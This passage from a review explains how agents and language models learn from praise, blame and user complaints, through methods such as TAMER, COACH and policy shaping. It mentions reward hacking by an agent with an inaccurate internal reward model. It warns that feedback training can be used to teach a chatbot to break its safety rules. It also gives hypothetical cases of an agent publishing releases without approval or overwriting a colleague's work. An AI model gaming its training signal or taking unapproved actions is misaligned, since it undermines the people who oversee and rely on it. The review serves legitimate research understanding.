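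This weakens part of the case against user feedback. When Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of rewrite with a reward model, the one based on the complaint scored higher in only 48% of cases, even when the complaint was included in the model's input. GPT-4 scored both of their benchmarks, so the same bias may have affected the training results. The bias can't easily explain all of them, because GPT-4 also gave the complaint-based rewrites higher scores on MT-Bench.

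The evidence from real conversations also has weaknesses. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI system to judge whether a revision had resolved the complaint, and measured its agreement with human judgments using Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for a sample of 63 real cases. The results on planted errors are therefore stronger evidence that feedback helps, although a model wrote the complaints about those errors.

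They had also filtered the real feedback, keeping only the half or so that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. A shared assistant trained on all the feedback could apply one user's diet to other people's recipes. An assistant that adapts to a single person could use the discarded half too.

The two groups also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer that provoked it, and they trained no models. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on repaired answers makes a model better at other requests. A complaint can help a model repair one answer without making it better at other requests. For example, a developer's remark about one button can help an agent fix that button without making the agent a better designer.

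### Why the wording matters

Suppose an app crashes after an agent updates a library. The developer could write "That's wrong", "The new library crashes on older phones", or "Go back to the previous version of the library". A program that records only approval and disapproval would score all three as −1, although each gives the agent more information than the one before.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared these levels of detail on their planted errors. Telling the large model only that its answer was wrong raised its success rate by about 3 percentage points, describing the problem raised it by 6, and explaining how to fix it raised it by 9. The small model gained 10, 17 and 32 points. When the error was a reversed cause and effect, the large model did worse when told only that its answer was wrong than with no feedback, repairing 80% of the answers instead of 85%. That result comes from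 only about 100 questions and may be due to chance, but a model told only that its answer is wrong could well change the wrong part.

One way to keep the content of a correction is to turn it into instructions. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026), a model reads the user's replies and writes a list of rules for improving the original answer. Each rule has to state what to do, not what to avoid. The model ignores small talk and new questions, and it can leave the list empty if the user is satisfied and suggests nothing specific.

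Jin and colleagues tested whether richer complaints also make better training data. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on rewritten answers and measured how often an AI judge preferred its output to a standard set of answers. The model won 22.5% of comparisons before training, 43.6% after training on rewrites guided by users' messages, and 48.1% after training on rewrites guided by their private notes. The notes also revealed more than twice as many unsatisfactory answers as the messages did, so the extra gain may come partly from having more examples.

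### Learning from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a way to train a model on a user's complaint without first turning it into a score or a rewritten answer. After the user responds to an answer, the same model recalculates the probability of each word in that answer, this time with the user's response as added input. Training then makes the model less likely to use a word in that situation if its probability fell, and more likely if it rose.

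Let *x* be the conversation before the answer and *o* the user's next message. For each word or punctuation mark *y*ᵢ in the answer, the training signal is

*A*ᵢ = log [P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, the answer so far) / P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, the answer so far)]

In the earlier example, a user wanted only YES or NO and got a full sentence beginning "YES,". To illustrate with invented figures, the model might originally give "YES" a probability of 0.7 and the comma after it 0.6, then give them 0.9 and 0.03 once the complaint is in its context. The signal for "YES" is log(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.25, and the signal for the comma is log(0.03/0.6) ≈ −3.0. Training would keep the answer and discourage the model from continuing the sentence, whereas a score of −1 for the whole reply would also penalize the correct word.

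The method therefore works out which part of a response the feedback is about and how good or bad that part was, which are the two things Metz and colleagues' translation function has to supply. It also handles messages that contain no feedback. When a user asked for an email and then sent a multiplication problem, the signal was close to zero for every word of the email.

The researchers tested the method on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. After training, Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five measures. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9 to 46.1) but got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding problems (9.0 to 7.8). When trained on randomly chosen conversations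 instead, Qwen3-8B gained less in general helpfulness and also got slightly worse at maths and coding. The improvement on IFEval goes against Liu and colleagues' worry that learning from complaints makes models worse at following clear instructions.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a simulation, a second language model played a user who preferred concise, casual writing, and it also judged the results. The first model learned this style, and after 50 interactions its summaries were judged better than the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Real people, however, are less consistent than the simulated user and say less about what they want.

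An agent that adapts this quickly can also learn the wrong lesson quickly. The prompt tells the model to use the user's message to guide its answer, so it is unlikely to check whether the complaint is fair. The researchers warn that the method does not distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. Praising a chatbot for breaking its safety rules would therefore train it to break them.

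### Do the lessons apply to another agent?

A recorded complaint is about one answer, and the log does not show how the user would have reacted to a different one. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) fills a similar gap by using a simulated user to train an assistant that predicts reactions to its drafts. The simulated user replies only to the draft it is shown, so the researchers ask it afterwards how it would have replied to the discarded drafts. A company that has only a log can't ask its real users that question.

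Kim and colleagues instead built simulated developers from the logs, so that a new agent could get reactions to its own work. They worked out from each of 89 recorded coding sessions what the developer wanted, what work the developer would accept, and what had prompted each request. To check that a simulated developer reacted as the real one would, they had it work with two new agents, one told to repeat the actions the real developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. They expected the second agent to score better if the simulation was faithful. The score combined the share of the developer's goals that the agent met with the number of messages the developer had to send.

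With Kim and colleagues' simulated developers, the agent that avoided the criticised actions did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, winning 66.3% of comparisons when ties count as half a win. With three other designs of simulated user, it won 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. The simulated developers were therefore better at telling the two agents apart. The result does not show that the original complaints were justified, because the test relies on the assumption that avoiding the criticised actions was an improvement. Both agents also worked on the tasks that had produced the complaints, where a correction is most likely to apply.

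## How does an agent learn directly from praise and blame?

An agent can learn from praise and blame without working out why the person gave them. Its designers need a rule for turning each reaction into a change of policy, so they have to decide what a reaction measures. When a developer presses +1 after a coding agent runs some tests, the +1 might be a score for how good the action was, a vote that the action was right, or a sign that the agent did better than usual. Researchers have built different algorithms for each interpretation, and feedback that improves one agent can make another worse. The basic ideas date from 2009 to 2019, when researchers tried them on small games and simple robots. More recently, researchers have mostly asked people for richer feedback.

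### Predicting the trainer's reaction

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, a framework in which an agent learns to predict its trainer's reactions. Let *H*(*s*, *a*) be the feedback the trainer would give for action *a* in situation *s*, and *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) the agent's estimate of it. The agent chooses

*a* = arg max *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*)

which means the action with the highest predicted feedback. Suppose the agent expects +0.2 for running the tests and the trainer gives +1. The error is 0.8, so the agent raises its estimate for that action, and for similar actions in similar situations, by a fraction of the error. If the trainer gives no feedback, the agent leaves its estimates alone, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

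In Knox and Stone's experiments, the agent did not need to try actions at random. A good trainer keeps criticising a bad action until the agent's estimate for it drops below that for another action, which the agent then tries. This fails if the trainer doesn't know a better action exists.

People take time to react, which makes it harder to tell which action a reaction is about. In Mountain Car, a game in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to build speed, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, but people need at least 0.2 seconds to respond. Knox and Stone assumed that each reaction was about something that happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit according to how much of that period each action filled. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

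This works for a car on a screen, but a window that short would not help a developer whose app crashes an hour after the agent publishes it. A longer window would include the library update that caused the crash, but also everything else the agent did that morning. Knox and Stone left delayed results and hidden behaviour for future work.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and 19 trained them to play Mountain Car. The trainers watched the game and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. After two practice runs, their Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines by the third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer eventually did far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

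### Why TAMER does not chase praise

A dog trained with TAMER would avoid the positive reward cycle that kept the earlier dog out of the house. From the middle tile, it would compare only the feedback it expected for its next step. It would expect +1 for going forward and −0.5 for stepping back, so it would go in. If its owner added half a point of encouragement to every step, those values would become +1.5 and 0, and the dog would still go in.

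Knox and Stone justify ignoring future feedback by assuming that the trainer has already thought about the future. A person who praises a move in Tetris has considered how it will affect the board later, so the agent doesn't need to work this out again. But if the trainer reacts only to immediate results, the agent will also ignore later consequences. Shah, Halpern and colleagues simulated this on a grid of 100 squares in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). TAMER performed poorly when the feedback was only the immediate reward for each step, while a standard algorithm that added up future rewards did well. A developer who thanks an agent whenever a test passes may be giving feedback only on immediate results.

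TAMER can also go in circles if the trainer is so generous that a wrong step earns the most praise. Eggers and colleagues tried to prevent this with a version that checks the trainer's feedback against the game's score. When the trainer praises too many bad actions, this version randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In a small test where two-thirds of the feedback was positive, the ordinary agent never scored above −18 in ten rounds. The modified agent did better but never got above zero. The method is of limited use because an agent with a reliable score could learn from that score directly.

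### Counting votes for an action

A TAMER agent takes the size of each reaction seriously, although people differ in how they use numbers. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, use only whether a reaction is positive or negative, and treat it as evidence about whether the action was right. Let *C* be the probability that a piece of feedback is correct, and Δ the number of positive reactions to an action minus the number of negative ones. Then

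P(right) = *C*^Δ / [*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ]

Suppose a developer has praised an agent three times for asking before it publishes and complained about it once, so that Δ = 2. If her feedback is correct 80% of the time, the probability that asking is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. If it is correct only 60% of the time, the probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) ≈ 0.69. An agent that assumes 80% when the true rate is 60% will be far too confident that asking is right.

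The agent can combine this evidence with what it has learned from results. Griffith and colleagues multiply the two sets of probabilities and rescale the products so they add up to 1. For example, the agent might estimate from its own experience that asking first has a 30% chance of being the better action and publishing immediately has a 70% chance. With *C* = 0.8, the developer's feedback raises the chance for asking first to 87%. With *C* = 0.6, it rises to only 49%, so the agent still slightly favours publishing.

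Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They varied how often the teacher gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. Policy shaping had the best average result in six of eight tests against methods that first turned feedback into a reward or value. One of those methods added the feedback to the game's score. When feedback was rare or unreliable, an agent using this method could get stuck in an endless loop in Frogger, and in Pac-Man it moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost approached.

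The agent has to estimate *C*, the probability that the teacher's feedback is correct. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of wrong estimates with a teacher who was correct 80% of the time. An agent that assumed 55% learned little more than it would have without feedback, while one that assumed 100% learned faster than one that assumed 80%. The benefit of assuming 100% may be specific to these games, where the teacher commented often enough to correct its own mistakes. An agent that assumes its teacher is never wrong will rule out a good action after a single mistaken complaint and won't reconsider it until someone praises it.

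*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) found that an agent learned Pac-Man better from people's feedback than from a simulated teacher's. Twenty-six volunteers watched recorded games and marked moves as correct or bad. The agent then learned to play with the help of this feedback, treating it as correct 70% of the time. On the harder of two boards, the agent averaged 413 points over 1,000 games with human feedback, 372 with simulated feedback and 354 with none. The simulated teacher based its feedback on one winning strategy and criticised any departure from it, whereas people also approved of other ways to win.

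Policy shaping assumes that a teacher's mistakes are independent of one another. But a developer who thinks publishing causes the crashes, when her library updates are to blame, will make the same mistake every time. If *C* = 0.8, the agent will conclude after ten such complaints that the probability that publishing is right is about one in a million, and more complaints will make it more certain of the wrong answer. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again, but they did not change the formula to allow for this.

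### Judging an agent against its own habits

Both TAMER and policy shaping assume that an action deserves the same feedback whenever the agent takes it in the same situation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. On the first two walks, a bad dog went through the forbidden area, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

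Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the detour earned an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The feedback was therefore policy-dependent, meaning that the same step earned praise or criticism depending on the dog's earlier behavior. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves, which could be explained by tiredness, but tiredness can't easily explain a change from praise to criticism.

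MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*Q* is the long-term value of taking action *a* and then carrying on as usual, and *V* is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose skipping the tests is worth 2 points to a developer, a quick test 6 and a thorough test 10. A quick test then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4 if the agent always skips the tests, but 6 − 10 = −4 if it always runs thorough tests.

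The experiment fits this model only roughly. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, it does no better or worse than usual, so the advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving. If so, feedback depends on both what the agent usually does and what the trainer expects it to have learned by now.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each piece of feedback *f*, the agent changes its policy by

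Δ*θ* = *α* × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here *θ* stands for the numbers that determine the policy, *α* is the learning rate, and π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. The symbol ∇π(*s*, *a*) is the direction in which to move *θ* to make that action more likely. Dividing by π(*s*, *a*) stops common actions from having more influence just because the agent takes them more often.

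For example, an agent might run the tests with probability *π* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*θ*)), where *θ* is its only parameter. When it runs them, ∇*π* / *π* equals 1 − *π*. If the agent starts at 50% and the learning rate is 1, feedback of +1 after it runs the tests raises the probability to 62%, −1 lowers it to 38%, and 0 leaves it unchanged.

The difference from TAMER matters when praise fades. Suppose the developer gives +5 the first time the agent runs a thorough test and +1 once such tests are routine. A TAMER agent treats the +1 as evidence that thorough tests are worth less than it thought, and may switch to something else, whereas a COACH agent becomes slightly more likely to run thorough tests.

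MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used many quick rewards to teach a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder alone. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The small reward had lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving.

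COACH also works better than one might expect when a trainer is encouraging about everything. Suppose an agent runs the tests 90% of the time and the developer adds an extra point to her feedback whatever it does. The extra point makes testing a little more likely each time the agent runs the tests, and much less likely each time it skips them. The many small increases and the few large decreases cancel out on average, but they may not over a short period, so the agent could still settle on whatever it happened to try first.

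The robot experiments also used an eligibility trace, a fading memory of recent actions, so that one piece of feedback could affect several earlier decisions. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. For feedback of +1 or −1, an action's influence halved for about every 0.45 seconds since the robot took it. For a reward of +4, it halved only about every four minutes. The trainer could therefore give feedback on a single movement or on the last few minutes.

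With COACH, the trainer taught the robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. To teach the robot to approach the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4 for the whole sequence. TAMER learned three of the five but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from simpler behaviours. The comparison favours COACH, however, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how to take advantage of COACH.

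*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft. Shah and colleagues found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour when the trainer cares more about what happens soon, because it gives early and late feedback equal weight. In their example, one route earns 4 points immediately and 14 in total, while another earns 10 immediately and nothing more. COACH would take the first route even if the trainer were impatient.

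Shah and colleagues' version, E-COACH, gives later feedback less weight. They proved that it converges whether the trainer reports immediate rewards, says whether each action was right, or gives the action's advantage, although the resulting policy may be the best only among similar policies. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that feedback continues forever, but the dog's feedback ends when it enters the house. If every right step earned 1 and every wrong step 0, the direct route would be worth 1.9 and going in circles about 5.3, so E-COACH could bring back the positive reward cycle. They tested E-COACH only with consistent, simulated feedback.

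### Learning what a trainer's silence means

COACH and TAMER learn nothing when the trainer is silent. But if a trainer rarely praises good actions and always criticizes bad ones, silence suggests that the action was acceptable. Loftin and colleagues designed an algorithm called SABL to use this information. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, SABL treats feedback as evidence about the policy the trainer wants, and can also learn how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or criticism.

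Suppose one trainer praises 20% of right actions and criticises 90% of wrong ones. She is silent after 80% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones, so her silence multiplies the odds that an action was right by 8. Another trainer praises 90% of right actions and criticises only 20% of wrong ones. His silence divides the odds by 8. An agent that used the same rule to interpret both trainers' silence would learn the opposite of what one of them meant.

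In a study by Cederborg and colleagues, the volunteers training an agent were silent about 30% of the time. When the researchers gave them no instructions about silence, the agent learned best if it treated silence as approval. The researchers also told half of the volunteers that the agent would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Even with feedback from the second group, the agent did better when it treated silence as approval.

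Silence may have looked like approval only because most moves in the recorded games were sensible. An agent that treated every recorded move as good learned better than one that treated every move as bad. The volunteers may instead have ignored the instructions, but the first explanation is simpler. Instructions did affect the quality of the feedback, however. Telling people that silence meant approval lowered the agent's average on the harder board from 413 to 371, almost the same as with the simulated teacher.

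For an agent at work, silence can also mean that nobody looked. Suppose the developer has the first trainer's habits but checks only a tenth of what the agent does. She is now silent after 98% of right actions and 91% of wrong ones, so her silence multiplies the odds that an action was right by only 1.08. The agent would need to know which actions she had checked to learn much from her silence.

### Separating useful from acceptable

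*Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019) proposes a framework called STAR, in which a human teammate rates how effective an action was and separately marks it as acceptable or unacceptable. With a single score, the agent could not tell whether the person objected to the result of the action or to the way the agent behaved. The agent learns to predict both kinds of feedback, then chooses the action it predicts will be most effective among those it expects the team to accept.

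The researchers tested STAR on a version of Tetris in which two agents took turns placing coloured blocks. The team's goal was to clear as many rows as possible, but each agent also liked some pairs of neighbouring colours and disliked others. An agent's satisfaction with the board was the number of pairs it liked minus the number it disliked, and strong preferences counted double.

They tried two rules for which moves were acceptable. Under the stricter rule, an agent could not make a move that left its partner less satisfied. Under the other, it could not make a move that lowered the team's total satisfaction. If a move lowered the partner's satisfaction by 2 points and raised the agent's by 3, only the stricter rule would forbid it.

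Alkoby and colleagues then compared four ways of passing on the feedback over ten games. Agents that received only effectiveness ratings cleared the most rows but made many unacceptable moves. Those given only acceptability ratings made the fewest unacceptable moves but also cleared the fewest rows. Agents that received the two ratings through separate channels learned to play both effectively and acceptably, and by the last three games they cleared nearly as many rows as the researchers calculated was possible without breaking the rules.

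Agents that received both kinds of feedback through one channel cleared almost as many rows as those trained on effectiveness alone, but they also made about as many unacceptable moves, so they learned little from the feedback on acceptability. This could happen because opposite ratings cancel out when they are added together. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug quickly by overwriting a colleague's work, and a developer rates this +1 for effectiveness and −1 for acceptability. On another day the agent politely asks permission for a change that does nothing useful, which earns −1 and +1. Both add up to zero, although the agent should learn something different from each.

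Separate feedback channels might also have helped in Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, where people could have marked it as unacceptable for the agent to take their targets without calling it ineffective. But McDonald and Gonzalez, who studied partners that people could control, found that people do not always keep such judgements separate. STAR's tests could not reveal this problem because a program gave all the feedback, using a policy that a person had taught it.

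STAR also treats acceptability as all or nothing. The agent would reject a slightly rude action that saved the project just as firmly as a very rude one that achieved nothing. Alkoby and colleagues assume that an acceptable action always exists and that everyone on the team agrees on what is acceptable. A real team would need a way to express how serious an objection is and a way to settle disagreements.

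### Asking for more than good or bad

Newer methods try to get more information from each piece of feedback. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate short recordings of simulated robots on a scale with as many levels as they liked. Seven rated a robot arm reaching for a target and six rated a hopping robot, and each person gave 100 ratings per task.

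The R4 method learns a reward model from the order of the ratings. It repeatedly picks one recording from each level of a person's rating scale, predicts the total reward for each recording, and ranks the predictions. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the ratings. For example, if the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67.

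Unlike a TAMER agent, an agent trained with R4 maximises its total predicted reward over time. Rating whole recordings, rather than each step as the dog's trainers did, may give some protection against loops of praise, because someone who watches a robot go in circles can give the whole performance a low rating.

The participants used between 4 and 12 rating levels, and often gave different ratings to performances with similar task scores. Despite these differences, agents trained with R4 learned faster and scored higher than agents trained with an earlier rating-based method (p < 0.006 on both tasks). Kharyal and colleagues measured success by task score, so the result does not show whether each agent behaved as its rater preferred.

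R4 can also change the rating scale during training. Early on, when most attempts are poor, it uses several levels to distinguish bad attempts from very bad ones. As the agent improves, R4 merges those levels and adds new ones at the top. This could help with policy-dependent feedback, but the researchers tested it only with simulated ratings. The eight participants rated a fixed set of recordings, so they never saw an agent improve in response to their feedback.

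Another approach is to let people say which way an action should change. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), the trainer gives feedback such as "more to the left", and the system learns to predict these corrections and apply them in new situations. In a simulated billiards game, it sped up learning as much as a system that used good-or-bad scores, with about a fifth as many pieces of feedback. In a robot navigation task, it needed almost a tenth as many. These comparisons used simulated feedback, though the researchers also trained a real robot with feedback from people. Directions are easy to give when an action is a movement, but a coding agent would need something closer to a written correction.

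People also want different things, which becomes a problem when one agent learns from many users. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, group users who give similar good-or-bad labels and train one reward model for each group. The program starts with several reward models, then repeatedly assigns each user to the model that best explains their labels and retrains each model mainly on the users assigned to it. In simulated walking and running tasks with few and unreliable labels, this served users better than a single shared policy or a separate policy for each person. However, the method could also group people who misplace blame in the same way and treat their shared mistake as a preference.

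Language models can now learn from a complaint in words, but the older ideas still apply. A reward model that predicts how users will rate an answer serves the same purpose as TAMER's *Ĥ*. The method described earlier, which recalculates a model's word probabilities after a user's next message, is closer to COACH, because its signal shrinks towards zero once the model behaves as the user wants.

### Trainers who were not teammates

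Few of these experiments used many people, and in most of them the people only watched.

| Method | Who gave the feedback | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 9 people in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car | A game agent as it learned |
| Policy shaping, original tests | A program | A game agent as it learned |
| Policy shaping with human teachers | 26 people | Recorded games |
| COACH, robot tests | One of the researchers | A robot as it learned |
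| STAR | A program based on a policy taught by a person | Two game agents as they learned |
| R4, human tests | 8 people | Recorded robot movements |

Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of algorithms, published between 2012 and 2024, that learn from people's preferences. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms on anyone but themselves.

None of the people in the table worked on part of the task themselves, so they had no mistakes of their own to blame on the agent. They also saw all the behaviour they judged. A real teammate may therefore be more or less accurate than the 70% that Cederborg and colleagues assumed for their volunteers. Researchers could measure a teammate's accuracy by planting faults in both the agent's and the person's parts of a shared project and counting how often the person assigns blame correctly.

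## How can blame and approval revise an agent's model of what a person needs?

An agent can also treat praise and blame as clues to what a person needs, then work out for itself how to meet that need. But it has to make an assumption about why people praise and blame. If that assumption is wrong, more feedback can make the agent more confident in the wrong conclusion.

### Repeating what was praised, or working out why

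A developer might thank a coding agent for patching a login page in ten minutes on the morning of a product demonstration. An agent that repeats whatever earned praise will keep making quick patches, but one that works out why she was pleased might conclude that she needed a working page by noon, and take more care over the next patch if there is no deadline.

People seem to learn in the second way, at least in simple tasks. In an experiment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), participants accepted or rejected unequal offers, such as a 30:70 split, and received feedback from a teacher. A model in which participants inferred the teacher's preferences about inequality fitted their choices better than one in which they learned the value of accepting or rejecting each type of offer separately.

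Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tried something in between. Their simulated agent learned to predict a caregiver's rewards, much as a TAMER agent does, and rewarded itself with its own predictions after the caregiver left. For 6,000 attempts, the caregiver rewarded the agent for reaching a green square on a grid of 25 tiles. Each step forward carried a small penalty. Once the caregiver left, an ordinary reward-maximising agent soon stopped reaching the square, because moving was still penalised and arriving no longer earned anything. The agent with the internal model did as well as one whose caregiver had stayed. It also kept learning without the caregiver, and after training with one obstacle it learned to cope with five.

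However, the internal model has to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often, and sometimes went round in loops. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not want. Even an accurate model predicts only what the caregiver would reward, so if the caregiver rewarded the wrong things, the agent would keep doing them.

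### Feedback as evidence about a hidden goal

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to the goals that would explain it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a two-player game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. It should learn to serve her desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if she wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to make it for her.

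Earlier methods usually assumed that the person acted as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why this can be a mistake. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. If she thinks only of her own output, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot will conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's is worth 3.2 more.

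Blame can serve the same purpose. A developer who complains about an unapproved release that caused no trouble takes a minute now to prevent a worse release later. To teach well, though, she needs some idea of what the agent already believes. Li, Shi and colleagues point out in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* that earlier work assumed people could see a robot's beliefs directly. In their own work, the human has to estimate them from the robot's actions.

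*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a formula that covers many kinds of feedback, including blame. It treats a reaction as a choice among the reactions the person could have had, and assumes that she tends to choose the one that best fits her goal. Punishment then means that she expected something better than what the agent did. Let *d* be how much better the expected behaviour would have been for her, given a particular need. The probability that she blames the agent is

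P(blame | need) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*))

The number β sets how closely her reactions follow her need. If β = 0, she blames the agent half the time whatever she needs, so her blame carries no information. If β = 1, she blames it with probability 0.8 when *d* is about 1.4, and with probability 0.1 when *d* is about −2.2. The agent can then update its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(need | blame) = P(blame | need) × P(need) / P(blame)

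P(blame) is the average probability of blame over all the needs the agent considers, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

### One reprimand, worked through

A coding agent publishes a release without asking, the app crashes, and the developer blames the agent. The agent considers whether she needs to approve changes before they go out (A) or needs speed and can tolerate an occasional crash (B). It initially gives each a 50% probability (all figures here are invented).

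If she would blame the agent with probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B, then

P(A | blame) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

But 0.1 is probably too low. Someone who wants speed will still be annoyed when the app crashes, so the agent should expect bad outcomes to draw some blame whatever the person needs. If the probability of blame under B is 0.4, the answer falls to 0.67.

She may also be deflecting blame from herself, as people in some of the experiments on failed teams did. Let there be a 0.3 chance that she is deflecting, in which case she blames the agent whatever she needs:

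P(blame | A) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86

P(blame | B) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

The probability of A is now 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.58) ≈ 0.60, not much more than the agent believed before she said anything.

Whether this changes the agent's behaviour depends on how bad each mistake is. If an unwanted delay and an unapproved release are equally bad, the agent should ask first next time in all three cases. If an unwanted delay is three times as bad for her, it should ask only when the probability of A is above 0.75. It would then ask under the first set of assumptions and publish without asking under the other two.

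### Why repeated blame may not settle the matter

If the developer reprimands the agent after each of five crashes, the result depends heavily on what kind of thing deflection is.

| Assumption about deflection | Probability of A after one reprimand | After five reprimands |
|---|---|---|
| She never deflects | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| She deflects 30% of the time, independently on each occasion | 0.60 | 0.88 |
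| There is a 30% chance that she is someone who always deflects | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In the second row, deflection is like a bad mood that comes and goes. Each reprimand has a separate chance of being sincere, so five of them add up to fairly strong evidence. In the third row, it is a stable trait. If she has the trait, all five reprimands are worthless together:

P(five reprimands | A) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.53

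P(five reprimands | B) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.31

Repetition averages out errors only if they are independent. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high stays wrong however often someone reads it. In the developer example, the probability of A peaks at 0.66 after three reprimands, drops to 0.56 after ten, and then drifts back towards 0.5. An honest developer who needed to approve changes would let about one crash in five pass without comment, so an unbroken run of blame increasingly suggests a habit. After five reprimands, the probability that she always deflects has risen from 0.30 to 0.72, so the agent has learned more about how she assigns blame than about what she needs.

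Both *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* and policy shaping combine signals as if they were independent, so an agent that used either method would miss this.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any behaviour fits any reward function under some planner, so even an observer who knew everything a person does could not infer what she wants from her behaviour alone.

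Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The explanation that someone wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and always acts against her own wishes, is about as simple as the sensible one. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the language in which an explanation is written. Still, the agent needs some assumptions about people that it can't learn just by watching them, such as the assumption above that a deflector blames it every time.

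### What would separate a need from a habit

In the example, the most useful evidence is a crash that she saw and did not blame on the agent. Someone who always deflects would have blamed the agent, so she does not have that trait. After five reprimands and one such crash, the probability of A is 0.91, even though the sixth reaction alone favours B.

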